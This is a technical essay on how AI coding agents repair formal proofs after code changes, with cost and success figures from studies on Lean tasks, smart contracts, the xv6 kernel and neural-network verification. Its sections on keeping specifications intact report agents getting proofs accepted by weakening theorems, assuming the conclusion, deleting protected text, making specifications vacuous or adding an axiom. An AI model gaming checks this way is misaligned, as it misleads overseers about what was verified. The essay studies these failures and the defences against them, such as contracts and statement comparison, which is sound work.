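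Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the most capable models, these duties include evaluating the modified model and assessing its risks. The original developer's own later versions count as the same model, and the developer has to keep assessing that model's risks. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, for example, uses only a tiny fraction of the threshold.

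## Proof repair by AI agents and its cost

Developers of software verified with a proof assistant have a specification and a proof that the current version meets it. Nobody has both for a large language model. When the software's code changes, the proof assistant rechecks the old proof and reports the steps that no longer work. An AI agent then edits the proof and resubmits it until the proof assistant accepts it or the agent runs out of attempts.

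In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) built a simple version of this loop around the coding agent Claude Code. The agent receives the name of one lemma (an intermediate theorem) and writes a complete proof. If the proof assistant rejects it, the agent gets back the failing step, the error message and the *open goal*, the statement still left to prove at that point. It can try up to 30 times. A wrong attempt wastes time but can't produce a false proof, provided the statement of the lemma stays the same.

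The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. These were new proofs of existing lemmas, not repairs, and the model's training data may have included the published human proofs.

Automatic proof repair is older than coding agents. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) mentions PUMPKIN PATCH, a 2018 tool that learns patches for broken proofs from related changes to other proofs. Baldur (2023) uses a language model to repair whole proofs from error messages.

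### How often harmless edits break a proof

Mandiga and Li measured how often restructuring a program without changing its behavior breaks its proof. They started from 185 programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean and mechanically produced 458 rewritten programs. Each rewritten program first needed a Lean proof that it gives the same output as the original on every input. The specification therefore still held, so any failure of the old proof was due to how that proof was written.

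One of the tasks is a function that returns the last digit of a number $n$, which is the remainder when $n$ is divided by 10. The supplied proof first *unfolds* the function, replacing its name with its body, and then simplifies the result. Suppose a programmer moves the calculation into a helper function. Unfolding now produces only a call to the helper, so the next step has nothing to simplify and the proof fails. Repairing it requires adding the helper's name to the functions that the proof unfolds.

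The table compares the proofs that came with the tasks to proofs written by three specialized AI provers. A structural rewrite moves all or part of the code into a helper function.

| Source of the proofs | Tasks with a valid proof | Survived structural rewrites | Survived all rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied with the tasks | 46 | 4.3% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 31 | 13.3% | 59.3% |
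| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26 | 26.0% | 64.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29 | 26.8% | 64.6% |

The last column looks better partly because one kind of rewrite, which only gives the result a temporary name, never broke a proof.

Some proofs first state that the function equals its body and let Lean confirm this by computation. These proofs still worked after the move to a helper in all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs. But when the rewrite changed the expression itself, for example by swapping the two sides of an addition, these proofs failed in all three tasks. Proofs that used a general simplification step still worked after such changes in 17 of 19 tasks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that no single style of proof works after every kind of edit.

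Most of the structural breakages were easy to repair. Mandiga and Li tried three fixed edits, each of which only added the helper's name to an existing step. These edits repaired 109 of 139 eligible failures (51 of 54 in the supplied proofs and 58 of 85 in the AI provers' proofs). The median edit changed two tokens on one line. A survival rate of 4.3% is therefore a poor measure of how much work maintenance takes.

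The tasks were also very easy. The programs with supplied proofs have a median length of one line. The provers have at most 32 billion parameters, and with five attempts per task they found valid proofs for only 14–16% of the tasks. None of the rewrites changed what a program does, so the experiment leaves out the edits that took the most work for seL4, where new behaviour broke old invariants.

When a prover found several valid proofs for one task, they often differed in which rewrites they remained valid after. Developers could generate a few proofs, test each against likely edits, and keep the one that remains valid after the most edits.

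### Repairing the proof of a smart contract

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents prove that contracts for the Ethereum blockchain do only what a more readable specification allows. The proofs concern the compiled bytecode, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but recompiling can break a proof even if the source code hasn't changed.

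They measured repair costs on Safe, a widely used wallet contract. The first proof took the model GPT-6 Astra 18 hours and 14 minutes, with two prompts from people. For each repair, the agent received the old proof and the new version. It recompiled the contract, updated the specification until tests found no disagreement with the bytecode, and then repaired the proof. It was not allowed to look at proofs of other versions.

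| Change to Safe | Source lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Prompts | Agent time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to an earlier version | 11 / 58 | 3,216 / 3,917 | 1 | 1 h 41 min |
| First later change | 24 / 10 | 2,468 / 2,445 | 1 | 44 min |
| Second later change | 28 / 0 | 2,821 / 2,020 | 1 | 39 min |
| Third later change | 6 / 1 | 1,781 / 1,431 | 1 | 1 h 23 min |
| Different optimizer setting | none | 2,380 / 2,221 | 1 | 28 min |
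| New compiler pipeline | none | 11,437 / 7,501 | 14 | 11 h 3 min |

Each source change took between 4% and 9% of the time for the first proof. The agent changed thousands of lines of proof, but most of those edits only updated addresses, because inserting one instruction moves everything after it. It needed new reasoning only for the code that had really changed. The number of source lines was again a poor guide to the effort, since the change that added six lines took twice as long as the one that added 28. (Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be chance.)

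Switching to the compiler's newer pipeline changed no source code, but repairing the proof took 61% as long as the first proof. The new pipeline puts function bodies in different places, makes specialized copies of shared code and generates the input-reading code from scratch. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou describe the result as largely a new proof. The switch resembles retraining a network from scratch, which can produce nearly the same function from differently arranged parts.

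The new pipeline also required more human attention. The specification changed in six places to include checks that the compiler inserts, and the theorem gained a condition. People used seven of the 14 prompts to approve such changes and four to settle a disagreement about how the bytecode reads its inputs. The agent did almost all of the search $S$, while people mainly handled the revision $R$. The checking term $K$ was small, since Lean checks the original Safe proof in about 11 minutes.

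The whole evaluation ran on two $200-a-month subscriptions and finished within one billing month. It included proofs of nine large contracts, all successful, so the subscriptions cost at most about $44 per contract, even if none of that cost is assigned to the repairs. Repair times for other contracts may differ, since all six measurements come from Safe.

### A kernel proof that follows every recompilation

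The largest record of repairs by agents comes from xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* how they verified its kernel with Claude Code agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by tools. The project took 102 days, including building the verification framework. The first proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size, took about 20 person-years.

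The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several machines. These expenses don't include the researchers' own work, such as writing 6,058 prompts with 160,000 words in total and designing the overall structure of the proof. The subscription price may also be much lower than the computing cost. The agents processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all from a cache, which would cost over $17,000 even at ten cents per million.

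The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so every edit to the source affects it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the proof to a new version of the source 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of these updates:

| Measure | Result for 25 updates |
| --- | --- |
| Median agent time | 35 minutes |
| Median number of prompts | 2 |
| Shortest and longest | 2 minutes and 12.2 hours |
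| Total agent time | 39.5 hours |
| Share of the project's agent time | 1.8% |

If we split the subscription cost among the updates in proportion to agent time, the average update cost about $2. The median is more typical, because the longest update took almost a third of the total time. That update added a check to the C code, which changed the specification, and also moved most of the kernel's addresses.

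The agents had also built tools that made later updates easier. The proofs refer to most addresses by name, and scripts regenerate the basic facts about each function's instructions. The seL4 team similarly made its proofs easier to maintain by replacing fixed numbers for each circuit board with general conditions.

Updating the finished proof may take longer than these figures suggest. The proof was still growing during the project, so many of the updates probably affected a smaller version. Building and checking everything now takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, which is longer than the median update. A later Lean version of the proof can be checked about five times as fast.

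To keep checking times down, the agents often replaced general proof automation with detailed steps for one case. Klein and Kolanski recommended more general steps for seL4 because they survive more changes. With agents, accepting more breakages for faster checking can make sense, because $S$ has become cheaper and every repair attempt has to wait for the checker.

Changing specifications and invariants remained slow because the changes affected many files and the agents tended to discover one problem at a time, with each round taking about an hour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found it much easier to get agents to write new proofs than to revise old ones. Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then threw its work away and started again with a more precise goal.

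The agents were also bad at inventing abstractions. When they verified the file system, they described every operation in terms of the contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file record, a directory and a directory tree. After that, the agents could finish the proofs.

### Success rates and the cost of failures

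Both teams finished their projects, so neither record shows how much money a developer might spend on proofs that never succeed. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent wrote both the code and the proofs in one setting, and only the proofs for code it was given in the other. It had 90 minutes per repository and succeeded only if it proved every specification.

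The table divides each agent's total bill for all 43 repositories by the number it completed, so the cost includes the failures.

| Agent | Completed, code and proofs | Cost per success | Completed, proofs only | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | $106 | 25 | $119 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $248 | 10 | $228 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $317 | 2 | $396 |
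| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $464 | 6 | $182 |

The agent with the highest total cost had the lowest cost per success. Newer models probably do better, as the smart-contract proofs suggest, but Vero still shows what kind of proof is hard.

GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 87% of the specifications when it also wrote the code. Its failures were concentrated in a few repositories. If they had been spread at random, it would have completed almost none, because a repository has about 63 specifications on average. Ten of the 43 repositories were not completed by any agent in either setting. In one of these, a piggy-bank contract, every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, while the six concern every state that the contract can reach, so proving them requires an invariant. Running the same agents again would probably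 have added cost without completing the repository.

Vero tests agents on building verified software, and Ye and colleagues leave maintenance for future work. Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing repair in *VerusWeave*. They deleted parts of the proofs from verified concurrent programs written in Verus, an extension of the Rust programming language, and gave agents 20 minutes to fill the gaps without changing the code or the specification. This is harder than an ordinary repair because the old proof is missing, but also easier because a proof of exactly this code is known to exist.

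Four agents using GPT-5.6 Luna each filled 56 to 64 of 75 gaps (75–85%) when one gap was open at a time. When all the gaps in a module were open at once, they completed only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one. However, most of the drop may come from the number of gaps, which ranges from two to eight per module. An agent with an independent 80% chance of filling each gap would complete about seven of the 17 modules.

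A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, filled five of the seven single gaps that all the first agents had failed to fill, leaving two of the 75 open. Developers can safely combine agents in this way because the checker rejects any wrong proof. In Vero, by contrast, the weaker agents completed none of the repositories that the best agent had failed to complete in both settings.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Without a specification or a verifier, its fixes passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. When it was given a correct formal specification and had to prove that its fix met the specification, the success rate was 93.6–95.0%, depending on the verification system. When it had to write the specification itself, the rate was only 84.0–85.4%. In a separate test, auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications it wrote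 and rejected the others mostly because they left out part of the required behaviour.

For small repairs like these, the specification was a much bigger obstacle than the proof. The fixes changed an average of two functions and 14 lines. The proofs covered only a model of the changed code and relied on assumptions about the other functions it called, so they were far easier than a proof about a whole kernel.

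### What remains after a network verification fails

An agent can often see from a failed software proof what is missing. One xv6 proof got stuck on a function that changed a record of which process had started another. The function held a lock on the process, but a different lock protected that record, so the proof had no permission to write to it. The open goal led the researchers directly to a bug in the kernel. They could fix the function and keep the invariant, along with the proofs about code that the fix did not affect.

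An unfinished search through a network's behaviour also has open cases, but they are much less informative. In a typical case, unit 17 might be on, unit 40 off and the lower bound −0.3. This doesn't suggest a fact that would complete the proof, and it gives an agent no broken invariant to restore.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, no proof of the property exists. The same can happen with software. The xv6 project found 11 bugs, which engineers fixed with local edits to the code. A counterexample for a network is one input with a wrong output, but developers usually respond by retraining, which may change weights in every layer. The verifier then has to check all the other properties again, because some that used to hold may now fail.

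Rewording the proof was enough for the last-digit function, but it can't fix a timeout, because the verifier generates every step itself. A different argument sometimes can. In the hand-worked network at $w = 4$, splitting the input range never completes the proof, but the straight-line bound proves the property immediately. An agent that noticed such a bound could complete the proof.

Ma and colleagues note a similar difference between software verification systems. When a system relies on an automatic solver and the solver times out, there is "no recourse", whereas in Lean an agent can write the proof itself. But the agent still needs a reason why the statement is true. Programmers usually have a reason for each line of a program, and an agent can often work it out from the code, but nobody knows such a reason for most trained weights.

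### Where agents could still help with networks

Agents can already help build verifiers, as the competition tool Vibecheck showed. The other possibilities here are inferences from the results for software, not findings about networks.

A faster verifier would reduce $S$ for every property and every later update, so even an expensive improvement could be worthwhile for a network that changes every week. But an agent might speed up a verifier by introducing a mistake that makes it accept false properties. To rule this out, an agent could prove in Lean that the verifier's method of computing bounds is correct. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou point out that a verified compiler needs only one proof for all the programs it compiles. Similarly, a verified bounding method would need only one proof for all the networks it handles, and retraining would not affect that proof. The verifier would still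 have to run on each new version and could still time out.

Agents might also look for short arguments based on an explanation of how the network works, like the compact proofs for small transformers. Such an argument could survive some retraining if it doesn't depend on particular units. But agents may struggle to find one without help. In the xv6 work, they needed people to suggest the right abstractions, even though files and directories are familiar concepts. People have no comparable set of concepts to suggest for a large trained network.

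The evidence that agents can repair proofs applies most directly to the ordinary software around a network, such as a runtime shield. If the speedometer became less accurate, an agent could redo the few lines of arithmetic affected, but engineers would first have to redesign the shield if the network gained direct control of the motor. Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the shield's proof, so agents would only have to update the proof when the shield or its surroundings change.

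## Keeping the specification intact when AI repairs the proof

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether somebody has changed that statement. An agent that can edit the whole file can therefore get a failed proof accepted by changing the theorem. Now that an agent can repair even a kernel proof for a few dollars, much of the remaining cost comes from making sure the repaired proof still proves what the developers intended.

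### Three bad repairs of a true theorem

The theorem about the speed shield is that a car at or below 50 km/h is still at or below 50 after the next step. When the speedometer's error grows from 1 to 2 km/h, the right repair is to lower the shield's constant from 48 to 47. An agent that has to make the proof check could instead edit the theorem:

| Edit to the theorem | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Raise the limit to 51 km/h | true, but weaker than the developers wanted |
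| Assume that the error is still at most 1 km/h | true, but doesn't cover the new speedometer |
| Assume that the speedometer reads at least 3 km/h too high | true, but never applies, because the error is at most 2 km/h |

The proof assistant accepts all three. The last theorem is *vacuous*, meaning its assumptions can never all hold. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof would still check if the shield used 500 instead of 48.

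Developers can therefore check whether a normal situation, such as a true speed and a reading of 50 km/h, satisfies the assumptions. They can also break the program on purpose and check whether the proof fails. *P³* (2026), a paper on generating verified code, screens specifications similarly. It rejects any specification that the original project's own code doesn't satisfy, and scores the rest partly by how many deliberately broken versions of the code they rule out.

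Such scores are only a rough guide. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification that excluded valid inputs such as "+", and the verifier accepted it. The verifier also accepted an empty specification, which still scored 0.09 because the verifier failed on one broken version for an unrelated reason.

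### Checking the edits as well as the proof

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, use the term *false success* for a repair that the proof assistant accepts although the agent changed something it had no authority to change. Their remedy is a *contract*, a file that names the theorem, marks the text the agent may edit, and lists forbidden commands, such as the one that makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof. If $R$ is the original repository, $R'$ the agent's version and $C$ the contract, the rule for accepting a repair is

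$$\mathrm{Accept}(R, R', C) = \mathrm{Build}(R') \land \mathrm{Conforms}(R, R', C).$$

Isabelle checks $\mathrm{Build}$, and a separate program checks $\mathrm{Conforms}$ by comparing the two repositories. Every byte outside the marked region must be unchanged, the theorem must still exist, and the new version must not contain a forbidden command. The program rejects even harmless reformatting, because an exact boundary is easier to audit than a judgement about which changes are minor.

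Woodcock and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on twelve broken Isabelle proofs from four of their own projects. Six were real past failures, and the other six were created by deleting a working proof. They ran each of five workflows three times per task, for 36 runs per workflow.

| What the agent could edit | Attempts | Isabelle's error message | Valid repairs | False successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
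| Whole file | 1 | no | 22 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | yes | 24 | 0 |
| Whole file | up to 4 | from the start | 31 | 3 |
| Whole file | up to 4 | after the first failure | 32 | 3 |
| Proof only | up to 4 | from the start | 29 | 0 |

Six of the 144 final versions that Isabelle accepted were false successes. In one, the agent had added the conclusion as an assumption, which made the theorem trivial. In the other five, it had deleted protected text around the proof, which breaks the contract but doesn't necessarily weaken the theorem. All six came from two related tasks, so we can't infer a general rate from them.

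Letting the agent edit only the proof prevented false successes but produced two fewer valid repairs out of 36 than the most similar workflow. The difference may be slightly larger in practice, because the experiment ended a run at a false success, whereas a developer could reject the edit and let the agent try again. Some repairs also need a new lemma or definition, so the developer has to widen the contract deliberately to allow them.

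For Lean, a tool called Comparator gives the agent more freedom by letting it add any number of lemmas. As *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains, Comparator compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy and requires the same statement, the same definition of everything the statement depends on, and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Checking the definitions matters because an agent could otherwise leave the shield's theorem untouched and redefine "speed" as zero.

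After a software update, the trusted copy can't be identical to the old theorem, because the code is part of the statement. A person or a trusted script has to put the new code into the old statement and leave everything else unchanged.

This comparison takes little machine time. In *AXLE* (2026), Comparator took a median of 96 seconds per proof, while AXLE's own checker took less than a second. The two agreed in all 938 cases where both returned a verdict, though someone could craft a submission that passes only the faster check.

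### What went wrong with specifications in the xv6 project

Early in the xv6 project, one file held a function's specification, the definitions behind it and its proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents would change the specification to make the proof easier, or redefine concepts so that the function's guarantee became less useful or even vacuous. They then split each function's material into separate files, including one for the specification and one for the proof, which made it clear to agents what to leave alone. *Specula* (2026), a paper on checking models of system code, reports that agents may similarly weaken invariants to reach a goal.

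Keeping specifications in separate files guides an agent but doesn't stop it from changing them. In xv6, the final theorem about the whole system gives stronger protection. If an agent weakens one function's specification too far, the proofs that rely on it fail, and so does the proof of the final theorem. People can be less strict about the intermediate specifications as long as they review the final statement and the axioms behind it. One agent added an axiom to get around a kernel bug that it hadn't recognised. Listing the final theorem's axioms takes 17 minutes of each full build.

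Reviewing the final statement still takes a lot of reading. Its meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of the standard RISC-V processor model. The 4,627 lines are only 0.3% of the development, but *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) needs 170 lines, on top of Lean's mathematical library, to state its main theorems. A kernel's theorem also has to describe memory, devices and what the user sees on the screen.

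An error in a theorem's statement can go unnoticed when nobody reviews it closely. One theorem was meant to show that the file system survives a power failure, but it assumed that every reboot started with a fresh copy of the original disk, not the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded in a design document that the theorem was vacuous. The researchers hadn't read the whole document, which was full of low-level details, and learned of the problem only near the end of the kernel proof, when they asked whether all projects were complete. Neither CAPRI nor Comparator would have caught this, because the statement was wrong from the start.

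Correcting or strengthening existing specifications was the slowest part of the work. For example, the system call specifications repeatedly turned out to be too weak to prove the theorem about typing `echo hello world`. It helped to have other agents review a design first. One agent had been stuck for about two days on moving a proof to a more realistic memory model. It then exchanged drafts with two reviewing agents about ten times in a few hours, and finished the proof in another two hours.

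### Testing a specification before proving it

In their smart-contract project, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had agents test each specification before work on the proof began. A script translated the source code into a draft specification, and an agent completed it. The agent then ran the specification and the compiled contract on the same inputs (*differential testing*) and audited each function against the bytecode. For each of the seven contracts with detailed records, this took one to five hours and 1,325 to 4,025 random test cases.

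In most of the errors, the specification made a check earlier than the bytecode did. In others, it omitted checks that the compiler inserts and the source code doesn't show. One contract accepted a pointer of $2^{256} - 32$ because the compiled code reads it as −32, whereas the specification rejected it. The audits also found a known compiler bug in two contracts, which the random tests had missed, and the researchers switched to compiler versions without it.

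A specification that disagrees with the bytecode can't lead to a false proof here, because the theorem is that the two agree. The tests mainly avoid wasted proof time, and they miss some mismatches. On the lending contract Comet, the agent reported two more after 21 and 22 hours of proving. Differential tests also can't reveal a programmer's mistake that the script has copied from the source into the specification. To find such a mistake, somebody has to read the specification or prove something further about it, such as that all balances in a token contract add up to the total supply.

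Four of the nine main theorems hold only under added conditions:

- Comet and PoolManager limit the gas, the fee units that pay for computation. The lower limit is $8.9 \times 10^{15}$, and a whole block can supply less than $10^9$.
- Comet and MetaMorpho require the code that deploys the contract to be shorter than $2^{256}$ bytes, which it always is.
- PoolManager excludes requests for so many storage slots that a 256-bit calculation overflows. The contract answers such a request with a malformed list, so this condition seems to exclude calls that somebody could make.
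- LlamaLend Vault assumes that five stored addresses have the proper format.

None of these conditions makes a theorem vacuous. When an agent repaired the proof for the Safe wallet after the switch to a new compiler pipeline, it added another condition, which requires that the account running the code exists. Comparing texts can show that a condition is new, but deciding whether it is harmless takes knowledge of Ethereum.

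### Faults that the proof never covered

A specification can also describe the machine incorrectly. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) tests Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote and verified in Lean under human supervision. The proofs don't cover the parser that reads programs or the printer that writes assembly code, and they assume that a model of what each processor instruction does is correct.

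A script generated random sequences of instructions and compared the model's results with those of a real processor. In the first 30 minutes, 6,760 of 8,200 sequences (82%) exposed a fault. The script deliberately used many extreme values, so this is not an error rate for ordinary programs. Only four faults caused these failures, and a fifth turned up during the repairs. In one, the printer always used the same register, whichever one the instruction named. In another, the model compared decimal numbers as if they were integers, so the proofs were about a machine on which −1 is less than −2.

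Agents repaired all five faults for about $19, and the next 4,600 sequences exposed no others. The largest repair corrected the model's comparisons and replaced 24 lines of proof. Rinard found no sign that the agents had tailored the repairs to the tests. The part of the compiler that assigns registers also had a serious bug, but a verified checker rejected the faulty results, so the bug never produced a wrong program.

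Testing has found similar gaps in other verified systems. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random testing of a verified compression program found a memory error in Lean's runtime. In the xv6 project, 77 tests of the hardware model revealed 35 discrepancies with an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor. For example, the model's disk handled requests in order, but the emulator's could reorder them, so the researchers had to change the model and the disk driver's proof.

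### Work for every update and work for new requirements

Every update requires checking the proof, listing its axioms and confirming that the statement is unchanged except for the code. Machines can do all of this, so it belongs to the checking cost $K$. People have to revise and review the specification only when the intended behaviour changes or they find that the specification was wrong. This work is the cost $R$, and it usually also leads to a new proof search.

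Each repair to Safe changed thousands of lines of proof, but the four source changes added or removed only 43, 7, 22 and 6 lines of its 546-line specification, and the new optimizer setting changed none. A reviewer who trusts the checker can ignore the proof and read only the changed lines of the specification. For xv6, three updates to the processor model, which is part of what the theorem means, took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of agent time, compared with a median of 35 minutes for a kernel update.

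*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) predicts that the bottleneck will move from writing proofs to turning informal intentions into the right specification. That seems right for software whose purpose keeps changing. If developers recompile a kernel every week but change its intended behaviour four times a year, it needs 52 rounds of checking a year and only four reviews of the specification.

### When a network needs a new property

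Confirming that the specification is unchanged is even easier for networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines the standard language for network properties, keeps the property in a separate file from the network. Retraining replaces the network file, and comparing the property file with its earlier version shows whether it has changed. An agent could still get a failed property verified by reducing the radius $\varepsilon$, or by requiring an input to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4, which is impossible.

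A common definition of local robustness can change meaning when a network is retrained, even if nobody edits it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it using the label that the network gives to the original image. Suppose a retrained network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If a script then regenerates the property from the new network, the property will require all nearby images to be classified as speed limit signs too, and the verifier may prove it. Developers can avoid this by storing the correct label with the image.

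A new class requires a new property. With ten classes, verifying local robustness takes nine comparisons per image, one between the correct label and each other label. An eleventh class adds another comparison, and no stored certificate contains a bound for it. Some old properties may also become wrong. If the developers split "truck" into "truck" and "bus", a property that requires the label "truck" for a picture of a bus now requires the wrong label.

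Only engineers can decide how the specification should treat input from a new sensor. The ACAS Xu networks receive five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. Suppose a new version also receives the difference in height. The old property forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but doesn't mention height. If the engineers let the height difference take any value, the property forbids "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is three kilometres above. If they restrict it, they have to choose a limit, and the old proof doesn't show which limit is safe. They also have to decide which speeds and distances the properties should cover when the same network is put to a new use, such as in slow drones.

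Bosman and colleagues expect that, once the new property exists, a verifier can reuse some old proof data for a new image close to an old one, after checking that the data is still valid, but perhaps none if the network's structure changes significantly. The amount of human work depends on the kind of property. A script can write a robustness property for any image with a correct label. Cordeiro and colleagues call the ACAS Xu rules *domain-specific* because the rules depend on what the inputs mean, so people who understand the application have to write and review them.
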